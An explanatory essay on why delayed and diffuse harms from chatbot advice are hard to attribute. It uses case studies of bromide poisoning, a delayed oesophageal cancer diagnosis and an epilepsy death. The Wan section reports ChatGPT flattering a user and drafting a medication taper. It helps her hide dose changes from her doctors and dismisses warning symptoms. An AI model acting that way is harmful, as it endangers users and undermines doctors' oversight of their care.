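# Delayed and diffuse harms from AI advice, and why they are hard to attribute

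## How harm from advice is separated from its cause

People ask chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for advice about health, money, legal disputes and relationships, and the answers sometimes lead to harm. A delayed harm appears days, weeks or months after the conversation that contributed to it. Attribution means establishing that particular answers wholly or partly caused a particular outcome. An ordinary case, invented but medically realistic, illustrates why attribution so often fails.

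A 58-year-old man takes two drugs for high blood pressure, an ACE inhibitor and a diuretic. In March he asks a chatbot how to treat a sore knee. The chatbot suggests ibuprofen and does not ask about his other medicines. He takes it most days, the knee improves, and in April he would have called the advice good. In September a routine blood test shows that his kidneys are working less well than a year earlier. Regular ibuprofen can cause this, especially alongside the drugs he takes, but so can high blood pressure alone. He might well have bought ibuprofen without asking anyone. His doctor tells him to stop taking it, and neither of them thinks of the chatbot.

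Conversations like his are common. KFF (2026), a US health-policy research organisation, polled adults in February and March and found that 32% had turned to AI for health advice in the past year, 29% about physical health and 16% about mental health. In a separate KFF (2026) poll in May, 29% did so at least monthly, up from 17% two years before. By OpenAI's own count, more than 40 million people ask ChatGPT health questions every day (*AI as a Healthcare Ally*, 2026).

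Estimates of how many people use AI for financial advice depend on the question asked. In Verasight's *Three-quarters of Americans haven't used AI to manage money or investments*, a March 2026 survey that also counted general research, a quarter of US adults had used AI for their finances or investing. Kemp's *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* reports Gallup's finding that 18% of Americans who sought financial guidance had used AI. Three-quarters of adults had sought some kind of guidance, so these AI users made up 13 or 14% of all adults. The best figure for legal advice comes from the British survey behind *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*, by the law-reform charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab. Of 1,428 people with a recent legal dispute, 233 (16.3%) had asked a chatbot for help with it. Pew Research Center's *Search and work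 are the most common uses for chatbots* gives February 2026 figures showing that one in ten US adults uses chatbots for emotional support or advice.

For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic sampled a million conversations with its chatbot and kept about 639,000 from distinct users. In roughly 6% of those, people asked what they should do in their own lives, most often about health (27%) and career (26%), followed by relationships (12%) and personal finance (11%).

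### From an answer to a record

Before a harmful answer turns up in anyone's statistics, six things have to happen:

1. The user acts on the answer.
2. A bad outcome follows.
3. Someone recognises the outcome as harm, and not just as bad luck or the course of an illness.
4. Someone links the harm to the conversation.
5. Someone reports it.
6. Whoever receives the report counts it as a harm involving AI.

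Many conversations end before step 1 and cause no harm. Verasight found that 25% of adults had used AI for their finances, while 9% had made a decision about saving, budgeting or spending based on what it told them, and 5% had made a specific investment. Attribution becomes difficult once the harm has happened.

In a hypothetical case, a chatbot's advice harms 1,000 users. If 300 of them (30%) recognise the harm, 60 of those (20%) link it to the chat and 3 of those (5%) report it, then 997 cases go unreported without anyone hiding anything. Even the 3 reports are not counted as chatbot harms if the body that receives them has no category for chatbots.

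The calculation can't be run backwards to infer 1,000 harms from 3 reports, because nobody knows the percentages. If half of the victims recognised the harm, 30% of those made the link and 20% of those reported it, 3 reports would correspond to just 100 harmed people. Trends in reports are also unreliable, because a wave of news stories about chatbots could double the share of people who make the link, which would double reports with no change in how much harm the advice was doing.

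A doctor is often best placed to carry out steps 3 and 4. KFF found that 58% of those who used AI for physical health later followed up with a doctor or other provider, and that 42% of those who used it for mental health followed up with a mental health professional. For the others, asking the chatbot did not lead to a professional looking into the matter.

Harm from chatbot advice is harder to trace than older kinds of medical harm. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, point out that a clinician's advice is recorded in a chart, and that a harmful drug generates adverse-event reports, which together reveal a pattern no single clinician could have seen. With chatbots, they write, only the company that operates the model can see the exchange, so outsiders cannot study it. They add that fluent, confident prose gives the user no sign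 that anything went wrong, so someone wrongly reassured about a symptom may never connect a late diagnosis with the chat.

Their paper is an argument and contains no new data, and its claim that no record exists outside the platform is slightly overstated. Users can often open their own chat history, and 77 of JUSTICE's 233 chatbot users agreed to share conversations with the researchers. But someone has to think to ask for the chat, and it has to still exist. The physicians of a man who poisoned himself with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT were never able to retrieve his.

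### Delay, diffuseness, confounding and the missing counterfactual

Delay interferes most with step 4. By September, the man with the sore knee has had dozens of other conversations, some with the same chatbot, and has probably forgotten the one from March. He may also have deleted it. If the developer has since retired the model, asking the same question again gets an answer from a different system, which is weak evidence of what the original answer said. Delay also makes step 5 harder, because a report without the original text is easy to dismiss.

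Diffuse harm is spread over many people or many small decisions, so no single instance stands out. Suppose a chatbot steers a million savers towards funds that charge 0.2 percentage points a year more than equally good alternatives. If each saver has $20,000 invested, each loses $40 a year and together they lose $40 million, but hardly any of them will notice. This breaks step 3 for most savers and step 5 for the few who do notice, since $40 is too little to justify an evening of filling in forms.

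Confounding occurs when another factor influences both chatbot use and the outcome, which makes the link between them misleading. In medicine, chronic illness is the obvious example because it gives people more reasons to ask health questions and also makes them more likely to end up in hospital. Access to help is another such factor, and surveys show that it is uneven. KFF found that 30% of uninsured adults had used AI for mental health advice, against 14% of insured adults. Among Americans who sought financial guidance, Kemp reports that 21% of those under financial stress used AI, against 15% of those he classes as financially fulfilled. In JUSTICE's survey, 33.9% of chatbot users had sought a solicitor's advice on their dispute, compared with 44.6% of the others. People without insurance, savings or a solicitor tend to fare worse whether or not they use a chatbot, so a simple comparison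 of users with non-users would wrongly attribute some of their worse outcomes to the chatbot.

Confounding at step 4 can hide real links between advice and harm as well as create false ones. Adults under 30 are the most likely to ask AI about their physical health (36% did in KFF's poll), and they have low rates of most serious diseases. Without an adjustment for age, chatbot advice could appear to protect people.

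The remaining problem is that nobody can observe the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the same person without the advice. The man's doctor could have the full chat log, the pharmacy receipts and a year of blood tests and still not know whether he would have taken ibuprofen anyway. Step 4 can therefore fail even with complete records. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot tell from its transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom the person would have asked instead. Other sources of advice make the effect of the chatbot even harder to isolate. JUSTICE's chatbot users drew on an average of 3.7 sources of help, and only 6% had relied on the chatbot alone.

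Whether advice caused harm also depends on what it is compared with. In KFF's March poll, 19 per cent of AI health users gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason for turning to AI. For some of them, the realistic alternative was a web search or no advice, so even a mediocre answer may have left them better off. Harm that a chatbot prevents is also hard to attribute, because no one can observe what would have happened without the advice. It leaves even less of a trace than harm that occurs, because people don't file reports about illnesses they avoided.

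### Incident records and feedback signals

Harm from AI advice should appear in both incident records and feedback signals. Incident records are the database entries, official reports and court files that document harms linked to an AI system, and regulators, journalists and courts work from them. Feedback signals are the user ratings, preferences and usage data that developers use to train or choose models, so they affect what the next model will say. A harm can be absent from both, for different reasons.

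User feedback tends to come before a delayed harm appears. Claude's website has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under every response, and the natural time to press one is right after reading. At that point the man with the sore knee has a clear, friendly answer and no kidney trouble. For his September blood test to affect the feedback, he would have to find the March conversation and change his rating. Meanwhile he keeps using the chatbot, which looks like approval in usage data.

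Most people who use AI for health are satisfied with its answers. In KFF's March poll, 92% of those who had used it for physical health and 85% of those who had used it for mental health were at least somewhat satisfied with the quality of the responses. Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026 and found that nearly all chatbot health users consider the information at least somewhat helpful. These polls measure opinions of the answers, and respondents mostly cannot judge the answers' consequences. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on how people use AI advice and concludes that satisfaction and confidence are poor measures of appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. In one of the cited experiments, by Spatharioti and colleagues, people choosing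 between cars found search with a language model more satisfying even when their decisions were less accurate. OpenAI had the same problem on a large scale with its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which it withdrew within days because the model flattered users.

Developers also evaluate replies by methods other than thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Anthropic tested newer models for sycophancy using conversations that users had shared through the feedback button. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user even when doing so is inaccurate or against the user's interests. An automated grader judged only the text of the replies, so the test did not measure what users did afterward. Anthropic suggests interviewing people after they have received guidance as a way to find out.

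An incident record has to link a particular person's harm to a particular conversation. A developer can make its advice safer without that link. If it learned that one way of answering questions about painkillers led to slightly more kidney trouble than another, it could switch to the safer one without knowing which users had been harmed.

### Harm to a population and harm to one person

It can be possible to show that advice harmed a population without being able to show that it harmed any particular member. In an invented example, ten million people follow a certain kind of chatbot advice that affects their risk of an illness. The illness has a base rate, meaning how often it occurs anyway in a comparable population, of 25 cases per 100,000 people a year. Without the advice, 2,500 of these people would fall ill in a year. The advice raises the risk by a tenth, so 2,750 fall ill.

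The advice has caused 250 illnesses. That many in one town would be a scandal, but these are scattered among 2,500 others that look exactly the same and have other causes. All 2,750 patients used the chatbot before becoming ill, and nobody can tell from a blood test or chat log which 250 became ill because of the advice.

Epidemiologists express the increase as a relative risk, RR: the risk with the exposure (here, the advice) divided by the risk the same people would have had without it. Write R₁ for the risk with the advice and R₀ for the risk without. Of the cases among exposed people, the share due to the exposure is the excess risk divided by the total risk:

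(R₁ − R₀) / R₁ = (RR − 1) / RR

At a relative risk of 1.1, this share is 0.1/1.1, or about 9%, which matches 250 out of 2,750. It rises to a third at a relative risk of 1.5 and to half at 2. If the relative risk is below 2 and nothing else is known about a patient, their case more likely than not would have occurred anyway.

Suppose all 2,750 patients are equally likely to report to an incident database, at the earlier rate of 3 per 1,000. The database would receive about eight reports, and on average fewer than one would come from a person whom the advice made ill. A sceptic could investigate each report, find most of them unconvincing, and be right about nearly every one, yet still miss the 250 illnesses the advice caused.

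Among ten million users, the main obstacle to detecting an excess of 250 cases over an expected 2,500 is uncertainty about the base rate. An investigator must know, to well within 10%, how often these particular users would have fallen ill without the advice. If they are slightly sicker than the general population, with a true base rate of 27.5 per 100,000, then all 2,750 observed cases were to be expected and the advice caused none of them. If they are slightly healthier, at 22.5, the advice caused 500. Investigators cannot tell which is true from national health statistics, because chatbot users differ too much from other people in age and insurance. Statistical noise is a minor problem in a population this large, since chance moves a count of 2,500 by about 50 cases (its square root), a fifth of the excess. With only 100,000 users, noise would hide the effect, because the expected count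 would be 25, chance variation 5 and the excess 2.5.

A randomized trial would solve this, because its control group would supply the missing base rate. But the outcome is so rare that a one-year trial would need between six and seven million people in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a relative risk of 1.1 at the 5% significance level.

Even a correct relative risk does not by itself give one person's probability of causation, the chance that this patient would have stayed well without the advice. Reading the 9% as that probability assumes that the relative risk is free of confounding and that the advice never prevents the illness in anyone. If the advice caused 350 cases and prevented 100, the net excess would still be 250, but the advice would have caused about 13% of the cases. The formula also counts only extra cases within the year, so it leaves out a patient who would have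 fallen ill in November anyway but fell ill in March because of the advice.

The assumption that the patient resembles the average user is the most likely to fail. A study would measure a relative risk of 1.1 if the advice raised everyone's risk by a tenth, but also if it did nothing to 99% of users and multiplied the risk of the remaining 1% by eleven, say because they take a drug that interacts badly with whatever the chatbot recommends. In the second case, all 250 extra illnesses fall among 100,000 people who would otherwise have had 25, so the probability of causation is about 91% for a patient in that group and zero for everyone else. Distinguishing the two cases requires prescription and conversation records for the same people, but clinics and pharmacies hold the prescriptions while the chatbot's operator holds the conversations.

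## Bromide poisoning and a late cancer diagnosis

In August 2025, a case of bromide poisoning and a case of oesophageal cancer became public, and both patients had consulted ChatGPT. A single patient can be enough to identify the cause of an illness that almost never occurs without a particular exposure. This is now true of bromide poisoning but not of oesophageal cancer.

### The man who gave up chloride

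A 60-year-old man with no psychiatric or medical history came to an emergency department and said that his neighbour was poisoning him. He told the doctors that he took no medicines or supplements. His physical examination was normal, but his blood tests were not. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), written by his physicians, reports that they suspected bromide poisoning before they knew a chatbot was involved.

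The strangest result was his anion gap. Doctors calculate it by subtracting chloride and bicarbonate from sodium, and it normally comes out slightly positive, because blood also contains negative ions that the formula leaves out. His was:

141 − 126 − 36 = −21

Blood is electrically neutral, so a gap that far below zero usually means that one of the measurements is wrong. Here the wrong measurement was chloride, at 126 against a normal range of 98 to 108. The hospital measured chloride with an electrode that also responds to bromide, which is chemically similar, so it reads too high when the blood contains a lot of bromide. The physicians consulted Poison Control, ruled out two other explanations with further tests, and concluded that bromide poisoning, or bromism, was the most likely cause.

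Within 24 hours of admission the man was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and the doctors placed him on an involuntary psychiatric hold. They gave him intravenous fluids, electrolytes and the antipsychotic risperidone. As he improved, he described other recent symptoms that fitted bromism, including acne, fatigue, insomnia, slight unsteadiness and constant thirst. He said he had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and was surprised to find only advice about cutting down on sodium. He had studied nutrition at college, so he decided to experiment on himself by cutting out chloride instead. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months.

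A specialised test measured his bromide level at 1,700 milligrams per litre, more than 230 times the top of the reference range (7.3). He spent three weeks in hospital, came off risperidone before he left, and was still stable two weeks later.

His recovery alone would have been weak evidence that bromide caused his psychosis. He had received fluids, electrolytes and an antipsychotic at around the same time, and his very restrictive diet had left him short of vitamin B12, which can itself cause psychiatric symptoms. The bromide level makes these other explanations much less likely. Hardly anyone has that much bromide in their blood, and psychosis is a known effect in those who do. The relative risk is so large that bromide causes almost every case of psychosis among people with such levels.

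Bromism used to be harder to trace. In the early 20th century it may have contributed to as many as 8% of psychiatric admissions, because many over-the-counter remedies for insomnia, hysteria and anxiety contained bromide. A doctor who found bromide in a patient then would have learned little about which product it came from, and would have had trouble telling the drug's effects from the complaint it was meant to treat. US regulators removed bromide from medicines between 1975 and 1989. Bromism became rare as a result, which is a large part of why this man's doctors could be so confident.

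### The missing conversation

A blood test can detect bromide but not its source. Defayette, Anibaldi and colleagues describe one source, a drug prescribed for the muscle disease myasthenia gravis, in *A case report of elevated bromide levels from pyridostigmine bromide*. Dietary supplements and large doses of the cough medicine dextromethorphan are others. The link to ChatGPT therefore depended on the man's own account, which he could give only once treatment had made him lucid. If he had forgotten the conversation or been too embarrassed to mention it, his doctors could have made the same diagnosis and published a paper on bromism without mentioning AI.

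The physicians never saw the conversation, so they inferred from the timeline that he had used either ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. Their paper does not explain why they didn't see it, but a hospital has no routine way to obtain a patient's ChatGPT history, as it might obtain a chart from another clinic. DeVerna and colleagues propose giving users a legal right of access to their health conversations.

The physicians then asked ChatGPT 3.5 what chloride can be replaced with. The reply included bromide and said that context matters, but it gave no specific health warning. ChatGPT also did not ask why they wanted to know, as they presume a medical professional would have done. Replies vary between attempts and depend on everything earlier in the conversation, so the test shows that such an answer was possible but not what the man read. The physicians acknowledge that they will never know that for certain.

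The missing text matters for judging the chatbot. The man said he had read that bromide can replace chloride, and his physicians add that this was probably meant for other purposes, such as cleaning. If the chatbot gave an answer about cleaning that he misapplied to his diet, that would be a different failure from recommending that he eat sodium bromide. Retellings tend to omit this uncertainty. DeVerna and colleagues, for example, write that he made the switch following the chatbot's advice, which is more than his physicians claim.

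The man had already looked for information on replacing chloride and had found only advice about sodium, which suggests that he might not have come across bromide without ChatGPT. But he was determined to run the experiment, and with more searching he might have found bromide on a chemistry website. Bromide almost certainly made him ill, but the explanation for why he took it, though plausible, is unverified.

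### Warren Tierney's throat

Warren Tierney, a former psychologist from Killarney in Ireland, was 37 when he developed a sore throat and then trouble swallowing in 2025. He described his symptoms to ChatGPT over several weeks. Doctors later diagnosed stage 4 adenocarcinoma of the oesophagus, a cancer of the gullet that had spread to distant parts of the body. Tierney told the Daily Mail that ChatGPT had "probably delayed" him in getting serious attention. The Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi and Al-Sibai, in *ChatGPT Told a Man His Symptoms Were Fine*, both relay that interview.

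The newspaper saw extracts of this conversation, so parts of it are public, unlike the bromide conversation. One reply read: "Cancer? Highly unlikely—no red-flag symptoms, stable, improving." But difficulty swallowing is the first symptom listed by the Oesophageal Cancer Fund, an Irish charity, in an appeal reported in *25 years on* (Murphy, 2026). In the Irish Examiner's *I couldn't eat without choking and I had persistent heartburn*, a cancer nurse advises seeing a GP about such symptoms, especially if they last three weeks or more. Tierney had evidently mentioned his swallowing. When he reported that he could get a cookie down after starting blood-thinning medication, ChatGPT called this a "very encouraging sign".

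Tierney has said that the chatbot was right about the statistical likelihood and that his case happened to be the exception. Ireland has about 520 new cases of oesophageal cancer a year in a population of more than five million, and few of those patients are in their thirties, so "highly unlikely" may have been a fair estimate, but it was a poor reason to wait. Someone who can't swallow properly should see a doctor even if the chance of cancer is only a few per cent, because missing it does far more harm than an unnecessary appointment.

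The extracts are a few sentences from weeks of conversation, chosen for a newspaper story, so readers can't tell from them whether ChatGPT ever advised him to see a doctor. He may already have been in contact with doctors. Blood thinners usually require a prescription, and in another reply ChatGPT promised to "walk with you through every result that comes", which sounds as though he was expecting test results.

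His wife's account adds to the uncertainty. In the family's fundraising appeal, *Help our kids grow up with a Dad*, Dore writes that doctors sent him home with reflux tablets and that the couple then had to beg A&E staff to take his symptoms seriously. The appeal does not mention ChatGPT and gives no dates. MedBound Times' *A Father Trusted AI Over Doctors* places the reflux tablets before the chats, while Mathrubhumi reports that he turned to ChatGPT instead of visiting a doctor. If the tablets came first, the chatbot reinforced a doctor's mistaken reassurance. If they came later, ChatGPT may have delayed his first appointment, but an earlier appointment might only have led to the reflux tablets sooner.

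Tierney has also attributed his late diagnosis to looking after his wife, who had been through two difficult pregnancies, and their two small children, and to a "systemic male belief" that he didn't need a doctor. When asked about him, OpenAI said that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition, much as it had in response to Live Science's report on the bromide case, *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*.

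### What the delay cost him

Even the length of the delay is uncertain. Mathrubhumi reports Tierney's estimate that he probably lost at least two months before his diagnosis. Al-Sibai writes that Tierney's trust in ChatGPT "probably cost" him a few months of life. These are very different claims, because a two-month delay in diagnosis could shorten a patient's life by decades or not at all.

To say what it cost Tierney, someone would need to know when he would have reached a correct diagnosis without ChatGPT, how far the cancer had spread by that date, and how survival differs between that stage and stage 4. Let p be the probability that on the earlier date the cancer was still at a more treatable stage. Then, roughly:

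lost chance of survival = p × (survival at the earlier stage − survival at stage 4)

The news reports give five-year survival of 5 to 10% and no figures for earlier stages, so suppose, for illustration, that the rates are 30% at an earlier stage and 5% at the stage when he was diagnosed. The delay then reduced his chance of surviving five years by 2.5 percentage points if p is 10%, and by 20 points if p is 80%. There is no published information about Tierney that shows which is closer. An earlier scan would be the best evidence, but none of the accounts mentions one. Oesophageal tumours often cause trouble swallowing only once they are fairly large, which would make p lower, but that is a generalisation about other patients.

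Reliable survival rates by stage would not fully solve the problem, because survival is counted from diagnosis. A patient whose cancer is diagnosed two months earlier lives two months longer after diagnosis even if treatment does nothing. Epidemiologists call this lead-time bias. It makes early diagnosis look more valuable than it is, so it would exaggerate the harm the chatbot did.

A complete chat log would fill few of these gaps. It could show what Tierney asked, whether ChatGPT ever recommended a doctor and perhaps when he decided to wait, but not the size of his tumour in the spring. In the bromide case, no conversation survives, but a blood test was decisive. Across the two cases, medical evidence did more than chat records to make a cause identifiable.

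It also affects which cases get published. Bromism is rare enough that doctors will write up a single patient for a medical journal. Nobody would write up a late diagnosis of oesophageal cancer for its own sake, because doctors see them regularly. Tierney's chart might record only reflux tablets followed by stage 4 disease. His case became known because he made the link himself, had kept the chats and was willing to talk to a newspaper. (*ChatGPT's Misleading Medical Advice Delays Cancer Diagnosis*, a machine-written entry in an OECD incident monitor, now states as fact that the chatbot caused the delay.) If chatbots led another twenty Irish patients a year to put off seeing a doctor about symptoms of the same cancer, each case would look like an ordinary late diagnosis.

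Claims that a chatbot saved someone's life have the same weakness. In OpenAI's *When answers ran out, she asked ChatGPT* (2026), Lauren Bannon credits the chatbot with saving her life, because it led her to press for a thyroid antibody test and doctors then found thyroid cancer. She may be right, but nobody knows when her doctors would otherwise have found the cancer, or whether the difference in timing would have mattered.

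### Would a search engine have served him better?

A sceptic could rightly reply that people misread symptoms and put off seeing doctors long before chatbots existed. The Irish Cancer Society's *Linda's Story* describes a woman of 48 who began choking on food in October 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release. Her GP blamed her weight, and she was diagnosed with oesophageal cancer the following March. In a survey for the Oesophageal Cancer Fund, nearly 70% of respondents were not confident that they would recognise the disease's early warning signs, though most felt able to treat heartburn themselves.

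Researchers can test the objection by randomly assigning people to different sources of help and counting how many choose the right level of care. Many people use chatbots for this decision. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a KFF poll in which 41% of those who used AI for health information said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider.

*Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies and found that language models working alone chose the right level of care in 57.8 to 76.0% of cases, compared with 47.3 to 62.4% for laypeople. These results suggest that chatbots could help, but they don't measure what happens when a layperson consults one.

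*Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested that with 600 people in Germany. Each participant read one of 27 symptom descriptions written by real patients and chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and self-care. They then saw advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a specialised symptom checker, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5% in the Ada group. The ChatGPT advice made no measurable difference, with accuracy at 54.8% before and 54.2% after. Participants saw prepared answers and did not chat with either system, so the ChatGPT result can't be explained by participants leaving out symptoms or asking leading questions.

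A larger trial, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 1,298 British adults to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group free to use any method they would use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site such as the NHS's. For everyday medical scenarios, participants chose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they were considering.

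Chatbot users chose the right level of care no more often than the control group, and 43% of choices across all the groups were correct. The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher in the control group. Participants in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was, which can delay care.

The models did much better without the participants. Given the full scenarios, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to find out what went wrong. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out important information, and only seven of those users supplied more later. The models also gave inconsistent answers. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one got advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark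 room. Even when a model mentioned the right condition, users often failed to pick it out from the others.

Developers could easily miss this problem. Bean and colleagues replaced the human participants with patients simulated by a language model. These chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, and their results only weakly predicted which scenarios real people would get wrong.

These trials support much of the sceptic's case, since they give no reason to think that the average person in Tierney's position would have chosen better care with a search engine. But they don't show that chatbots are harmless by comparison. With 1,800 responses from chatbot users and 600 from the control group, the margin of error on the difference in choosing care is nearly five percentage points. If ten million people a year asked a chatbot whether to see a doctor, a two-point disadvantage would mean 200,000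 more wrong decisions, and a trial of this size would probably miss it. Harms to some users could also be offset by benefits to others, and so not appear in the average.

Both trials also used older models. They ran in 2024, so they are a reasonable guide to what Tierney was using but a weaker one to current systems. Better models may not solve the communication problem. *CARE-Bench* uses ChatGPT-5.5's May 2026 answer about dizziness to show how a reply with relevant medical content can still send mixed signals about what to do. In a newer trial, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), users of two specialised Google chatbots more often felt prepared for a doctor's visit than users of a basic one. But these people were preparing for a visit rather than deciding whether to make one, and they answered a survey immediately after the conversation.

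Tierney's experience also differed from the trials in that he went back to ChatGPT over several weeks, reported small improvements and received warm, personal encouragement, including a joke about buying him a Guinness if it turned out to be cancer. A search engine doesn't offer such encouragement. The difference could matter a great deal, but neither trial tested whether repeated reassurance makes people wait longer. Bean and colleagues used written scenarios to limit the risks to participants, so their trial could measure wrong choices but not late diagnoses.

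## Bowen Wan's medication withdrawal and proof of causation in court

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle with severe epilepsy, died in February 2026 after coming off her seizure medication using a plan that ChatGPT had drawn up. Her parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 27 October. Her case is far better documented than the bromide poisoning or Warren Tierney's late diagnosis because her whole conversation with ChatGPT survives, with more than 270,000 messages over three years. It is still uncertain whether the chatbot caused her death.

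The New York Times obtained the chat history and quotes many of the messages in its report, which The Indian Express republished as *When ChatGPT's medical advice led to tragedy*. Other details come only from the parents' complaint. No court has ruled on any of their allegations, according to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* (2026).

### What the log and the complaint contain

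Wan had epilepsy from her early teens. A drug controlled it for more than a decade and then stopped working. By the time she went on disability leave from Amazon in 2021, she sometimes had more than one seizure a day. She rarely left her flat except to buy groceries. In the last year or so of her life, her doctors raised the dose of a newer drug, lamotrigine, and her seizures fell to a few a month.

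She started using ChatGPT in 2023 for advice about relationships, health insurance and disability benefits. By 2025 she was sending it more than 1,500 messages a week and had told it that she was starting to see it as a friend. That spring her neurologist, Nicholas Poolos, prescribed an antidepressant, and she worried that it would slow her thinking. In the log, ChatGPT drafts her messages to him and then agrees that she could take less than he prescribed without telling him. Poolos told the Times that he did not know a chatbot was helping to write her messages.

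In November 2025 Amazon told Wan it would lay her off. To stay in the United States she needed a new job by mid-February, which meant technical tests and interviews in English, and she believed that lamotrigine was making her speech stilted. In January she asked ChatGPT about taking a lower dose to help with interviews, and it called the idea reasonable and achievable. When she asked how much lower she could go, and how fast, it answered each question with a new schedule. At first it also suggested consulting a doctor, but within hours it was praising her for no longer relying on one. The final plan took her dose to zero in under a month.

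When she later hid the plan from her primary care doctor, ChatGPT called this a "solid avoidance strategy" in a message quoted by the Times. Her parents' complaint, as summarised in IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her* (2026), goes further, alleging that ChatGPT advised her to conceal the change before an appointment on 29 January, at which she also refused a blood test.

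Four days into the reduction she became confused while reading. The next day she was using her computer on the sofa, then found herself in bed with no memory of getting there, which reminded her of earlier seizures. ChatGPT said the confusion came from her brain taking back control from the drug, and the missing time from a "low-power mode" before sleep. In early February she fell silent for minutes during a phone call with her father. When she described the call to ChatGPT the next day, it told her not to worry too much about her health. By the Times's count she expressed concern about the reduction at least 158 times. 凤凰网科技's *27万条消息与最后的断药计划* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Times report, adds that ChatGPT sometimes recommended a medical professional, but often failed to when she described dangerous symptoms.

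After stopping the drug, she asked whether she should start taking it again and come off it more slowly. ChatGPT told her to stay off it the next day. Her last message, late on 11 February, was about head pain, and her parents allege that ChatGPT replied that the pain wasn't dangerous. The medical examiner estimated that she died on 12 February. A family friend found her body two days later, while her parents watched from China on a video call.

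The medical examiner recorded the death as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy (SUDEP). According to Mint's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o's alleged role in woman's death* (2026), a blood test found 0.64 micrograms of lamotrigine per millilitre, about a fifth of the minimum therapeutic level.

Wan's doctors could not have linked her death to ChatGPT, because they didn't know that she had reduced her medication or that the chatbot had played a part. Her parents made the link when they looked through her phone while settling her affairs. If she had deleted the conversations, or locked the phone with a code they didn't know, the official record would have shown only that a woman with severe epilepsy died with too little medicine in her blood. Neurologists see many patients who skip doses, so nobody would have had much reason to ask about a chatbot.

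### Did stopping the drug kill her?

The parents' case depends on showing both that ChatGPT led her to stop the drug and that stopping it led to her death. Medical evidence bears mainly on the second claim.

The low blood level fits the log and is good evidence that she did what she told ChatGPT she was doing, which a chat history alone can't prove. Drug concentrations can change after death, but only a very large error would make a normal level look this low. The symptoms she reported also began within days of the first reductions, and some resembled her earlier seizures.

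Poolos told the Times that he would never have considered taking her off a drug that was clearly working, and that for him to do so would have been malpractice. His statement is often quoted as evidence of causation, but it mostly concerns how dangerous the plan was. It is strong evidence that the advice was bad. It does not establish that the advice caused her death, because a patient can follow terrible advice and die of something that would have killed her anyway.

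That possibility is serious with SUDEP because doctors diagnose it by exclusion. The diagnosis means that a person with epilepsy died suddenly and an examination found no other cause, such as drowning or a heart attack. SUDEP often follows a seizure, but it also happens to people who take their medicine every day. According to a 2017 guideline from the American Academy of Neurology and the American Epilepsy Society, about 1.2 in every 1,000 adults with epilepsy die of it each year. The Epilepsy Foundation, a US charity, puts the rate for people with uncontrolled seizures at more than 1 in 150 a year.

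Wan was still having seizures every month, so the second figure is closer to her situation. A risk of 1 in 150 a year is about 1 in 1,800 in any given month. The chance that her death was a coincidence depends on how much likelier the death was with the withdrawal than without it. It isn't simply 1 in 1,800, because death within a month is also unlikely after someone stops a seizure drug.

Randomized trials give a rough idea. Ryvlin, Cucherat and Rheims (2011), in *Risk of sudden unexpected death in epilepsy in patients given adjunctive antiepileptic treatment for refractory seizures*, pooled 112 trials in which people with uncontrolled epilepsy added either a new drug or a placebo to their usual treatment. SUDEP occurred at a rate of 6.9 per 1,000 people a year on placebo and 0.9 on effective doses of the drug. By the relative-risk formula for the share of cases due to an exposure, going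 without the drug would account for:

(6.9 − 0.9) / 6.9 ≈ 87%

of the deaths among people on placebo. This figure is shaky for Wan. It rests on about 20 deaths, and the people on placebo were still taking their other medicines and had not just withdrawn from anything. Withdrawal can itself provoke seizures, so her relative risk may have been higher than in the trials. On the other hand, lamotrigine hadn't stopped her seizures, so her risk while taking it was probably well above 0.9 per 1,000. If it was already 1 in 150, the withdrawal would have had to raise it above 1 in 75 before it became the more likely explanation.

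Wan relapsed into confusion and lost time shortly before her death, so stopping lamotrigine probably killed her. The evidence for this is good, but much weaker than the evidence that bromide caused the psychosis of the man who gave up salt.

### What would she have done without ChatGPT?

Wan wanted to take less of the drug before she asked ChatGPT about it. Her father told the Times that she had sometimes changed her medication herself because of side effects. 新周刊's *华人女工程师癫痫离世”背后* (2026), a long article in a Chinese magazine, describes two such occasions. At 17, in the summer before university, she stopped her medicine for the first time. In 2021, less than three weeks after a doctor put her on a new drug, she stopped taking it because of exhaustion and trouble speaking and walking. She also refused brain surgery because she feared what it would do to her mind. In January 2026 she had a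 deadline, a strong reason to want clearer speech, and little trust in her doctors. OpenAI could reasonably argue that she would have reduced her dose whatever a chatbot told her.

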